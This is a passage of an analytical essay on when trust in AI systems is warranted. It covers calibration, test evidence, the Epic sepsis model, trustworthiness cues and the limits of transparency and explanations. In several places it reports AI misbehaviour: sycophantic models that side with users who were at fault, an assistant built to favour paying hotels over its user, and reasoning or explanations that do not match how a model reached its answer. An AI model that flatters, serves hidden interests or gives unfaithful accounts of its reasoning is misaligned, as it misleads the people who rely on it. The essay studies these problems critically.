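A real study would also need a control group whose system stayed the same, since people change their habits out of boredom or practice too. Miller, who helped write the definitions, adds that participants need a task with measurable results, something to lose (usually a small bonus) and a free choice about whether to rely on the machine. Free choice matters because a caseworker may accept a recommendation only to avoid an argument with her manager. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has read good test results for a medical AI and wishes he could check its outputs, but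 is not free to do so. Because he has no choice, his failure to check is not evidence of whether he trusts the AI.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that asking people to rate their trust in a system can mislead, because they may misjudge how trustworthy it is. Miller notes that people's reported trust often does not match their behavior, and he recommends measuring both. Researchers have several ways to measure reliance.

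Many experiments already include the second step. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found that about 40 per cent compared people's reported trust with what the system could do. Most often, the researchers varied the system's reliability. In one experiment, it fell from 100 per cent to 67, then to 50, then to zero. Other researchers kept reliability fixed and compared trust ratings with it. That method could not have distinguished the two groups of caseworkers before the replacement.

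Outside the laboratory, the second step is often impossible. A hospital could hardly install a less accurate score to see whether its surgeons noticed, and Miller accepts that his methods do not work where researchers cannot alter a system's trustworthiness. The hospital could still compare its surgeons' behaviour before and after an update that happened to change the score's accuracy, but this would be weaker evidence because other things on the ward change too.

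### Warrant without calibration

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how trustworthy the system is. Before the replacement, the caseworkers who saw only the interface were close to calibrated, since they accepted 85 recommendations and 90 were correct, but their trust was unwarranted. Trust can also be warranted and badly calibrated, because the definition requires trust to change but does not specify the direction or the amount. Suppose the worse system uses more confident wording, and some caseworkers respond by accepting 97 of its recommendations. Their trust counts as warranted under the definition because the alteration changed it. The trust of caseworkers who went from 85 acceptances to 80 would also count as warranted.

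Ferrario and Loi argue that if trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them does not justify any particular level of trust. In their example, a physician stops checking a medical AI's outputs because a new feature displays summary statistics of its training data. They call his trust warranted but unjustified because he responded to a real property of the system, but far too strongly.

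The definition is also loose in another way, because it requires only that some alteration could in theory change the person's trust, and a drastic enough alteration would change almost anyone's. If the office's system began recommending refusal for every claim, even the caseworkers who saw only the screen would notice. Taken literally, the definition would make nearly all trust warranted. The experiment avoids this by measuring how much trust changes, but the result means little unless researchers also report how large the alteration was. A more informative report would say that the first group's trust hardly responds to a loss of 30 correct answers in 100, and would leave open how it would respond to a loss of 80.

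Much of the literature treats warranted trust and calibrated trust as the same thing. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, read "warranted" as "calibrated", and Jacovi and colleagues invite this reading by noting that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated". Miller repeats the causal definition but includes a table that labels any trust in a trustworthy machine "warranted", which would include trust that comes from the interface. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish the two with the example of a shopper who trusts a website because of its polished design, and whose trust may be appropriate without being warranted.

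The simplest fix is to require that trust rise when the system improves and fall when it gets worse, and to test separately whether trust ends up at a suitable level. A designer could meet one requirement and fail the other.

### How a change reaches the user

A change in a system's quality can alter a person's trust only if she gets some evidence of it. Announcing an update is not enough, since people tend to assume that updates are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested what else might help. Their 280 online participants watched a software agent move around a grid, earning points for some coloured balls and losing points for others and for touching lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and received an updated version that fitted their corrections. The researchers told participants who compared versions that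 an update could make the agent worse.

Some participants compared the old and new versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected, and others on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the contrasting board were correct 72.7 per cent of the time, against 42.0 per cent for those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for judging the agent on that board alone, at least when the update had helped (89.8 per cent correct against 77.7). Each demonstration was therefore good evidence of either how the agent played on one board or how it played across boards, but not both. Participants also felt that the familiar board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which evidence they need.

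At the end, participants could play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. Those who delegated had significantly better agents than those who did not, but only among participants who had seen contrasting boards. This is roughly what one would expect if the agent's quality affected trust, although it is a correlation from a simple game. The software also needed the true scores of both versions to choose the contrasting boards, and a benefits office would rarely have such scores.

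Trust based on reputation responds slowly to changes in quality. Suppose a company has sold twenty good systems and a hospital trusts the twenty-first because of them. If only the twenty-first had been bad, the hospital would have trusted it just as much, at least until complaints spread. Its trust in that system is therefore unwarranted by the causal test. But if the company had built bad systems all along, it would have no such reputation, and the hospital would not have trusted it. The hospital's trust depends on quality across many products but may not respond to a fault in any one of them. It still has a better basis than trust in a handsome interface, since the company earned its reputation with systems that worked.

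Jacovi and colleagues class trust that rests on the developer as trust between people, and they say their definition of warrant does not apply to it. This keeps the definition simple, but a hospital buying a particular system may have to judge it mostly by its maker's reputation.

### Good reasons and good systems

A surgeon who must decide this morning whether to follow a score cannot run the experiment on herself, so she has to rely on the evidence she has. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) would count her trust as justified in an evidential sense if she has good reason to think the score trustworthy, and in a factual sense if it really is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws much the same distinction between justified and well-grounded trust.

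Manzini and colleagues think the factual sense is what ultimately matters, but they work with the evidential one because people can act only on the evidence they have. They also hold that good evidence makes trust reasonable but not obligatory, so two surgeons could read the same test report and reach different decisions without either being at fault.

Trust can satisfy both senses and still fail the causal test. Ferrario and Loi mention a person whose belief that an AI is trustworthy is true and well supported, but who would have believed it even if the AI had been untrustworthy. They compare this to a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified but true only by luck. For example, a surgeon might trust her AI because of a careful report that, through a mix-up, describes a different but equally good product. Ferrario and Loi consider such cases of little practical interest, but the cases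 may be more common than that suggests, because a vendor can keep circulating last year's test report after changing the model. Ferrario and Loi's ideal is trust that is both justified and warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues explain that sociologists call trust in a person justified if the person did not betray it, partly because ability and good intentions do not guarantee success. A capable and willing friend may catch a cold. They think AI systems avoid this difficulty because they have no real intentions and their capabilities are well defined, so they do not define warrant by results. The claim about capabilities seems optimistic. A readmission score's accuracy depends on which patients arrive and how nurses record their symptoms, so it can drop one winter even if nobody has changed the software. Being capable of keeping its contract is therefore not enough, because the hospital needs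 the score to actually keep it on the ward.

### Warranted distrust

Starke and Ienca describe a patient from an ethnic minority who distrusts a diagnostic system because she knows its developers trained it only on data from other populations. A second patient distrusts an untrustworthy system because he believes the company's chief executive belongs to a secret cabal. Both avoid bad advice, but only her distrust is warranted, because he would have distrusted a good system too.

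Few systems will meet every contract that matters, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that warranted distrust allows people to use an imperfect one. In the invented benefits office, suppose the weaker system was right on 48 of 50 claims from people with steady wages and on only 12 of 50 from people with irregular hours. Caseworkers who distrusted it only on claims from people with irregular hours could accept the other 50 recommendations, 48 of them right, and investigate the irregular-hours claims themselves. They would do much better than colleagues who accepted 62 without knowing where the errors were.

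Researchers rarely check whether people distrust the systems they should. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and gave them the field's most common trust questionnaire, whose designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. The answers fitted two separate scales better than one. If that is right, people who report low trust in a bad system may have no view of it rather than distrust it. However, the questionnaire measures distrust with negatively worded items, which people may answer differently for reasons unrelated to distrust.

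A person can also have good reasons for distrust that is unwarranted in the causal sense. A claimant whose benefits the office once cut off by mistake has good reason to distrust its replacement software, since the same office chose both the old software and the new. But if the new software is sound, his distrust is causally unwarranted because no fault in the software causes it. He cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the software is sound, so he will distrust it equally either way until the office shows him how it has performed on claims like his.

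## Evidence that earns trust and signals that only induce it

The benefits office could try to win the claimant's trust by showing him how the new software arrives at its recommendations, or how those recommendations have turned out. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on the first kind of evidence intrinsic and trust based on the second extrinsic. They compare this to a doctor whom patients may trust because she backs her advice with respectable studies, or because she has diagnosed people correctly for years.

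### Reasons and results

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the system really reasons and that this reasoning match her own view of how one ought to reason about the matter. A caseworker who learned that the software raised a claimant's risk score each time he telephoned the office would have grounds to reject it, because she knows that honest people telephone too. Understanding is not enough if the user cannot judge the reasoning. A small decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of questions, is easy to follow, but a layman who uses one to choose a cancer drug cannot tell whether it asks the right questions.

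The doctor with her studies is not a pure example of intrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues say that the patient need not understand the studies, as long as he knows that they are respectable and support her advice. But he knows this only because other people have assessed the research, so his trust is partly extrinsic. Most people's trust in software is probably also a mix of the two.

Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. The claimant cannot observe how the software will treat his next claim. He can see how it treated other claims, but this is useful evidence only if doing well on those claims requires being able to do well on his. So both the system and the test have to be good, because a weak system can pass an easy test.

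Evaluations come from three main sources. An expert can examine the system for people who cannot judge it themselves, but they must then decide which expert to believe. Results in use come from real cases, but nobody can choose which cases arise, and the right answer may never become known. For instance, the office may refuse an honest claim and go on believing it was false. Test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers, allow more control. A tester can build one to check a single contract, such as equal accuracy for two racial groups, but the cases may not resemble those the system will handle.

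Either kind of data supports trust only if the recorded answers are correct, the cases are representative, conditions have not changed much since the data were collected, and the measure matches the contract. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all of them. A claimant who hears that the software "passed a fairness test" therefore learns little unless he also knows which measure the test used.

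### What a clean test allows

Suppose a hospital tests its readmission score on 300 representative patients and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 22 per cent at an error rate of 1 in 200, and about 5 per cent at 1 in 100. The hospital can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. If it discharges 20,000 patients a year, the test result is consistent with up to about 200 serious errors a year.

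After *n* cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

The calculation covers only patients like those in the test. If 15 of the 300 came from the surgical ward and the test found no errors among them, the rate of serious errors in surgical patients could still be 18 per cent. If no surgical patients were tested, the test provides no figure for that ward, no matter how many medical patients the hospital adds.

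### A sepsis alert outside its makers' tests

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured how often the model would score a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing achieves 0.5 on this measure, called the area under the curve. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

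At the threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about one in eight of whom had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so the alert could have helped few patients.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's model came from definitions. Epic's developers had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and they dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it concerned "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians." Epic's figure was therefore accurate for a task of little use to hospitals, which buy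 an alert to find the patients their doctors have overlooked.

The results also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the same model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so the same score meant different things at different health systems.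 Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis.

Even these results may overstate the model's performance. The study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. All four hospital systems had also tuned the model first, so the results do not cover hospitals that skip this step. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model locally.

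In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Published evidence of poor performance had not been enough to make them replace it. They may have kept it without trusting it, because replacing hospital software takes money and time.

### Competence and conflicting interests

Unlike the sepsis alert, which did its job badly, a system can work well but serve somebody other than its user. Manzini and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of an AI assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when its makers have designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Three hundred valid bookings with correct dates would not reveal the problem. A test would have to compare her hotels with the ones she would have chosen if she had seen them all.

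They therefore set conditions for both the assistant and its developer. The assistant must be capable of what it is supposed to do and aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must be competent enough to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to make it serve the user. These motives and commitments are the hardest for a user to check, because the developer knows what the system optimises for and she does not.

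Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels:

- **Design.** Developers test the assistant for errors and misaligned behaviour. They also study how people use it, since some features lead users to overrate it.
- **Organisation.** Developers set up test teams that are independent of the product teams, monitor the assistant after release, and publish claims precise enough for others to prove false.
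- **Third parties.** Auditors, regulators and standards bodies check those claims, and users have somewhere to seek redress.

Each level makes up for a weakness in the one before. Design tests cannot anticipate everything that happens when millions of people use a product. Companies may break their promises for profit, and a firm that signs a set of principles improves its reputation at once and seldom suffers for breaking them. Volkswagen, one of the paper's examples of betrayed customers, corrupted the extrinsic evidence its customers had by fitting cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests.

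All six authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so their conclusion that a developer's own assurances are insufficient ran somewhat against their employer's interest. They leave open how much testing is enough, and they concede that documents can indicate trustworthiness but not fully prove it.

When people consult an assistant as a source of knowledge, they often cannot tell whether its answer is right, even after acting on it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three requirements for such systems. The first is demonstrable competence, which includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with change. For example, a system that learns of a new pope should revise what it says about the views of the Catholic Church.

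The second is falsifiability. Suppose the claimant asks an assistant how long he has to appeal, and it answers "thirty days". A falsifiable answer would name the regulation, state that the period runs from the date on the letter, and add that it would be longer if he had been in hospital. He could then look up the regulation and see whether the assistant was wrong. Marchal and colleagues also want the system to disclose how it weighed conflicting evidence, but they acknowledge that current models often give plausible accounts of their reasoning that do not match how they reached the answer. The regulation is safer to rely on because the claimant can check it without knowing anything about the model.

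Their third requirement is epistemically virtuous behaviour, meaning truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise a view. They judge this by what the system reliably does and set aside whether it has inner states. That seems reasonable, but the behaviour does have to be reliable. Any model can write "I may be mistaken", and the phrase is informative only if it appears more often when the model is mistaken.

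### Trustworthiness cues

Few users will read an audit before they ask an AI system a question, so they rely on trustworthiness cues. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies this term to any information in a system that contributes to a judgment of trust. The paper's model starts with the system's actual ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its workings, none of which users see directly. Users pick up cues from the system's output, its makers' disclosures, and the way it looks and responds. They then either examine the cues carefully or interpret them by a rule of thumb, or heuristic.

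Heuristics are often sensible. Someone who trusts an app because a regulator has certified it is relying on authority, and may well be right to. Other heuristics have little basis, such as the assumption that a system that offers numbers must be intelligent. Liao and Sundar cite an earlier researcher's survey of 2,500 people, who mentioned visual design most often when asked what they noticed in judging a website. People rely more on heuristics when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to judge more carefully, so a cue that is harmless to an expert may mislead a beginner.

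Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the system's makers use it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the system, and it leads the intended users to a well-calibrated judgment of that attribute. Whether a cue meets the third condition depends on the audience. For example, many people take an AI system's agreement with their own opinion as a sign that it is competent. This may be a fair guide for a doctor reading a diagnosis, because her opinion is usually sound, but it is a poor one for a patient with no medical training.

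To discourage fakes, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, which take money, time or effort to present believably, such as audits, thorough documentation and certification by established boards. They admit that the expense could drive out small firms. The idea comes from biology, where a signal is reliable if producing it is too great a burden for animals that lack the quality it signals. But their definition counts any investment, so it omits the condition that those without the quality can't produce the signal. A company with a bad model can also buy a lavish interface. They also rank a user-friendly visual explanation as more "expensive" than an accuracy figure, although a hospital would learn more from an honest accuracy figure on the right patients.

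### Fluency, confidence and a human manner

Conversational systems give people cues that older software lacked. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that people form impressions of AI much as they do of strangers, quickly and from very little information. Irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead people about strangers. One meta-analysis cited in the review found that a system's performance predicted trust in general algorithms and self-driving vehicles better than it predicted trust in robots and chatbots. Performance therefore seems to explain less of people's trust in systems that behave socially.

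Fluency is the most basic of these cues. Marchal and colleagues attribute language models' persuasiveness partly to answers that are coherent and sound authoritative even when the content is invented. The models also tend to express too much confidence, which makes it harder for users to assess what they read.

An assistant's stated confidence could be useful if it tracked accuracy. Suppose two assistants each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first sounds certain every time. The second sounds certain on 50 questions and gets 48 of them right; it sounds doubtful on the other 50 and gets 22 right. A user of the second knows which answers to check. But a third assistant could express doubt at random and sound just as thoughtful, and users could tell it apart from the second only by a record of results.

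A human manner affects trust more than polish does, because it changes what kind of relationship people think they are in. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which human-like behaviour partly made up for low reliability in winning trust, and other research in which people became attached to systems they knew were machines. Labelling a system as an AI will therefore not remove the effect. Manzini and colleagues do not want designers to avoid friendliness altogether. A friendly tutoring program may keep a child working at her calculus, which is harmless if she does not mistake the friendliness for mathematical skill.

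*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) reports that models trained to give warmer replies became less reliable. The instructions for making replies warmer called for caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but required every factual detail to stay the same. If the finding holds generally, warmth that comes from such training is a reason to trust a model's facts slightly less, though most people would treat it as a reason to trust them more. The finding concerns the models' answers and does not by itself establish how users respond to them.

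### Flattery

The clearest experiments on how users respond concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it was. From an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, they selected 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the 11 models they tested responded in 51 per cent of cases that the poster was not at fault.

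They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read one of these quarrels and imagined themselves as its author. Each then read an AI reply that either endorsed the author's conduct or sided with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had set the model either to endorse what people had done or not to.

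On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the second. They were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 1.45 points and 0.49. They also rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, the researchers gave half the replies a human-like style and half a machine-like one, and the effects of flattery held for both.

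In the first experiment, the researchers made the advice worse by the community's standard, and trust went up. If a causal test measured only whether trust had changed, this result would count as a success.

The forum's verdict on a quarrel can be wrong, and Cheng and colleagues note that it probably reflects American norms. In the second experiment, nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of them may have been in the right. Participants gave ratings and stated their intentions straight after one session, so the study did not test whether anyone later failed to apologise. But people who ask for an outside opinion presumably want one that could have gone against them. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, so users had less information for judging the advice.

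The work has held up on a larger scale. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people. They found that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. The incentive to flatter remains, because developers train models partly on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly. A company can therefore build an assistant that works against its users' interests without intending to.

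### Sorting the cues

A buyer or user can judge any of these signs by asking whether an untrustworthy system could show it as easily as a trustworthy one. A sign that is equally hard for both to show does not help tell them apart.

Suppose half of all readmission scores are good and make one serious error per 1,000 patients, while the other half are bad and make one per 50. If nine in ten of each kind have an attractive interface, seeing one leaves a hospital with even odds that the score is good. If the hospital tests a score on 300 of its own recent patients, a good one has about a 74 per cent chance of making no serious errors, and a bad one about 0.2 per cent. The odds that a score with no serious errors in the test is good are therefore better than 300 to 1. Although 300 cases are too few to prove a very low error rate, they provide excellent evidence of which kind of score the hospital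 has.

The hospital has to choose the patients and see every result. A supplier that could try several hundred batches and report only the clean one would make the sign cheap again. Other cues also depend on how people obtain them:

| Cue | What it takes for a bad system to show it | When it becomes evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handsome screen | A good designer | Never, as far as accuracy is concerned |
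| Confident wording | Nothing | When a record shows that confident answers are right more often |
| Warm manner | Some extra training | Never, as far as accuracy is concerned |
| Agreement with the user | Nothing | When the user is an expert and the system has not seen her opinion first |
| Supplier's accuracy figure | A convenient definition or choice of cases | When outsiders can repeat the test |
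| Certificate | A lenient certifier | When the certifier runs tests and fails some applicants |
| Clean trial on the buyer's own cases | Great luck | At once, for cases of the same kind |

The certificate is the most deceptive of these because it looks like third-party evidence. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could use "trustworthy" AI badges for "machine washing", much as companies use green labels to seem kinder to the environment than they are.

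A sign of knowledge can also become easier to produce without the knowledge. Clear prose on a medical question used to require a writer who knew some medicine, so readers who took it as a sign of knowledge were often right. A language model can now write such prose about a treatment that does not exist. Test sets can similarly lose their value, because a developer who has the questions can train a system on the answers. A hospital that relied on a score from a clean trial will therefore need 300 new patients to test the next version.

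## What transparency contributes to warranted trust

A hospital can test a score on 300 of its own patients, but a claimant or a single caseworker cannot run that kind of trial and must depend on what the office and its supplier tell them. Transparency contributes to warranted trust only if it leads people to trust good systems more and bad ones less. More trust is not always an improvement, since an attractive screen produces it too. Many writers on AI nevertheless assume that telling people more will help, and Ferrario and Loi collected papers that expect explanations to "engender", "generate", "gain" or "build" trust.

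### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" can mean at least four things. An organisation may disclose that it uses an AI system. It may publish documentation of the system's purpose, development and test results. It may explain a single output, such as one claimant's score. Or it may state how uncertain an output is, or which sources support it.

Disclosure mainly helps the affected person, who otherwise doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, software widely used in the United States that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioid painkillers. The score can affect how far a doctor believes a patient's account of her pain. A patient who doesn't know the score exists may conclude that the doctor simply dislikes her, but if she knows about it, she can ask what her score is and whether the records behind it are really hers. Disclosure alone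 doesn't give her a reason to think the score is good or bad.

Documentation is more useful to buyers and auditors, who can compare the developers' test cases with the cases they want the system to handle. The surgeon whose patient came back with sepsis would have learned from honest documentation that the company had tested its readmission score on very few surgical patients, but it could not have shown her whether the score was right about this man.

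An explanation of a single output is meant to help people check that output. One method that Durán and Pozzi describe, LIME, builds a simple model of how a complicated system behaves in cases close to the one being explained. If the system predicts flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted in favour of the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu, and the patient can check whether he ever had a headache.

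Statements of uncertainty help a decision-maker choose which outputs to examine, and she can use cited sources to check them. For example, if an assistant cites a regulation, both the caseworker and the claimant can read it.

### From publication to trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed that trust seemed to have declined as transparency increased. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness does little to prevent deception. Close relatives, for example, often trust one another without disclosing their finances. But people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", as when a head teacher writes a bland reference. O'Neill argued that people need "information whose accuracy they can check and assess for themselves" to place trust well.

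For information about an AI system to produce warranted trust, four things have to happen:

1. The information is true of the system.
2. It reaches the person who is deciding whether to trust the system.
3. She can assess it.
4. Her trust changes accordingly.

Suppose a supplier discovers that its risk score is often wrong about people with irregular hours, and says so in a notice to a benefits office. Of 100 caseworkers, 60 read the notice, 30 of those can tell which of their claims the error affects, and 15 of those start checking the affected claims themselves. These numbers are invented, but none seems unusually bad. The supplier has hidden nothing, yet the other 85 caseworkers go on using the score as before.

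Publishing more information can make it less likely to reach anyone. O'Neill warned of a flood of unsorted material, and an office can hide a disclosure as effectively by putting it on page nine of a form as by omitting it. Documentation often reaches only the department that buys the software.

Information may be useless to the person who receives it. A later briefing, *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where all too often it is not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable", and calls for communication instead. A claimant can do nothing with the fact that a model has an area under the curve of 0.81, but if the letter states that the office counted wages of £900 for March, he can check that figure against his payslip.

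O'Neill's standard is too strict if taken literally because, as she recognised, hardly anyone can assess the safety of a drug for themselves. A patient may rely on the surgeon who explains an operation, and a car buyer may rely on a colleague who knows about cars, but both must already trust their advisers. Publishing technical information can therefore help people who never read it, if they have good reason to trust someone who does.

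### Whether an explanation is true of the system

Durán and Pozzi describe Mr X, whom a machine-learning system classified as having a low income. He was 23, came from Vietnam, had left school after the eleventh grade and had never married. The result was surprising because he also had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were in the low-income group. A second program measured how strongly each fact about him had influenced the result. It attributed the classification mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin.

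This would be reassuring if the second program were right. Durán and Pozzi point out that such a program may be biased, overlook something important, or produce reports that suit the bank that runs it. A third program could explain the second, but then someone would have to vouch for the third. They think people must either keep adding programs until they reach one that humans can inspect, which is impractical, or accept one on faith.

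A third possibility is to test the explanation by its predictions. If Mr X's education mattered, changing only that entry in his file should change how likely the system is to classify his income as low. If his country of origin did not matter, changing it should make no difference. A tester can repeat this many times without understanding the system's code. The test is not conclusive, because a system may have two reasons for an output, each sufficient alone, and removing either one would then change nothing. Mr X also cannot run the test himself, because he has no access to the system.

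The same problem is easier to miss in language models because they explain themselves in fluent prose. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledged that these explanations are often not faithful. Suppose an assistant advises a caseworker to refuse a claim and cites missing bank statements as the reason. The caseworker, or more likely someone testing the assistant for the office, can add the statements and see whether the advice changes. The tester can also change the claimant's postcode, which the assistant never mentioned. If the advice changes with the postcode, the explanation left out a factor that affected the advice.

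Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not be what produces the answer. A tester can check by editing the reasoning to support the opposite conclusion and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. Human officials' explanations of their decisions may be no more accurate, and nobody can have a caseworker decide the same case afresh with only the postcode changed.

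Even a faithful explanation may not show whether the output is correct. In an example from Durán and Pozzi, a system classifies a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across. The patient is no better able to judge these reasons than the layman with the decision tree.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the experiments that had for some years seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In the earlier studies they compared, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with help, while the AI was right 87.0 per cent of the time. With such a large gap, almost anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their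 results.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

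In every condition with AI help, people and AI together did better than either alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on just showing the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

Explanations can leave people's overall accuracy unchanged while making them more likely to accept wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the share that the AI gets right. If explanations raise people's acceptance of right advice by *r* percentage points and of wrong advice by *w*, their accuracy changes by *ar* − (1 − *a*)*w* points. For an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, a rise of 2 points in the acceptance of right advice cancels a rise of 8 points in the acceptance of wrong advice. A benefits office that looked only at overall accuracy would see no difference, but caseworkers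 would correct fewer of the system's mistakes, and the claimants it was wrong about would be noticeably worse off.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how this happens. Three groups of 50 people each judged 50 reviews. When the AI highlighted only the words that supported its verdict, participants could read a highlighted, positive first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting words for both verdicts made people less inclined to follow wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting words for both verdicts only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve people's accuracy either.

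### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, are less pessimistic. They argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of a right answer. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it saves effort, and in many earlier experiments explanations hardly saved any. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains itself by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as making one's own estimate.

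In five studies, a total of 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, participants who saw explanations accepted wrong answers as often as those who saw only the AI's answer. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. Over-reliance also fell when participants could earn more for a right answer. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

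Mazes suit this theory unusually well. Finding the way out of a large maze can take a long time, but following a marked route takes only a few seconds, and a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is certainly right. Highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the AI's answer is right. Most explanations of a benefits decision fall somewhere between these two cases. "The file contains no statement for May" is almost as easy to check as a route through a maze, but "the claimant's pattern of earnings resembles past false claims" is hard enough to check that a caseworker may reasonably give up. The two sets of experiments therefore seem compatible. An explanation helps people catch errors when they can check it quickly and the check settles the question. Otherwise, it may work mainly as a trustworthiness cue.

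More recent evidence remains mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. It classed the effect of the interventions as positive in 7 studies, negative in 5, and not explicit in 6. These figures cover interventions in general, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so it is risky to apply the results to doctors or experienced caseworkers.

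### Whose trust an explanation can support

Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust in an AI system only if explanations help to justify a belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the user to monitor the system less. They doubt that explanations often meet either requirement. Test results are the natural evidence of reliability, and a user who studies an explanation is monitoring the system, so she is hardly trusting it more.

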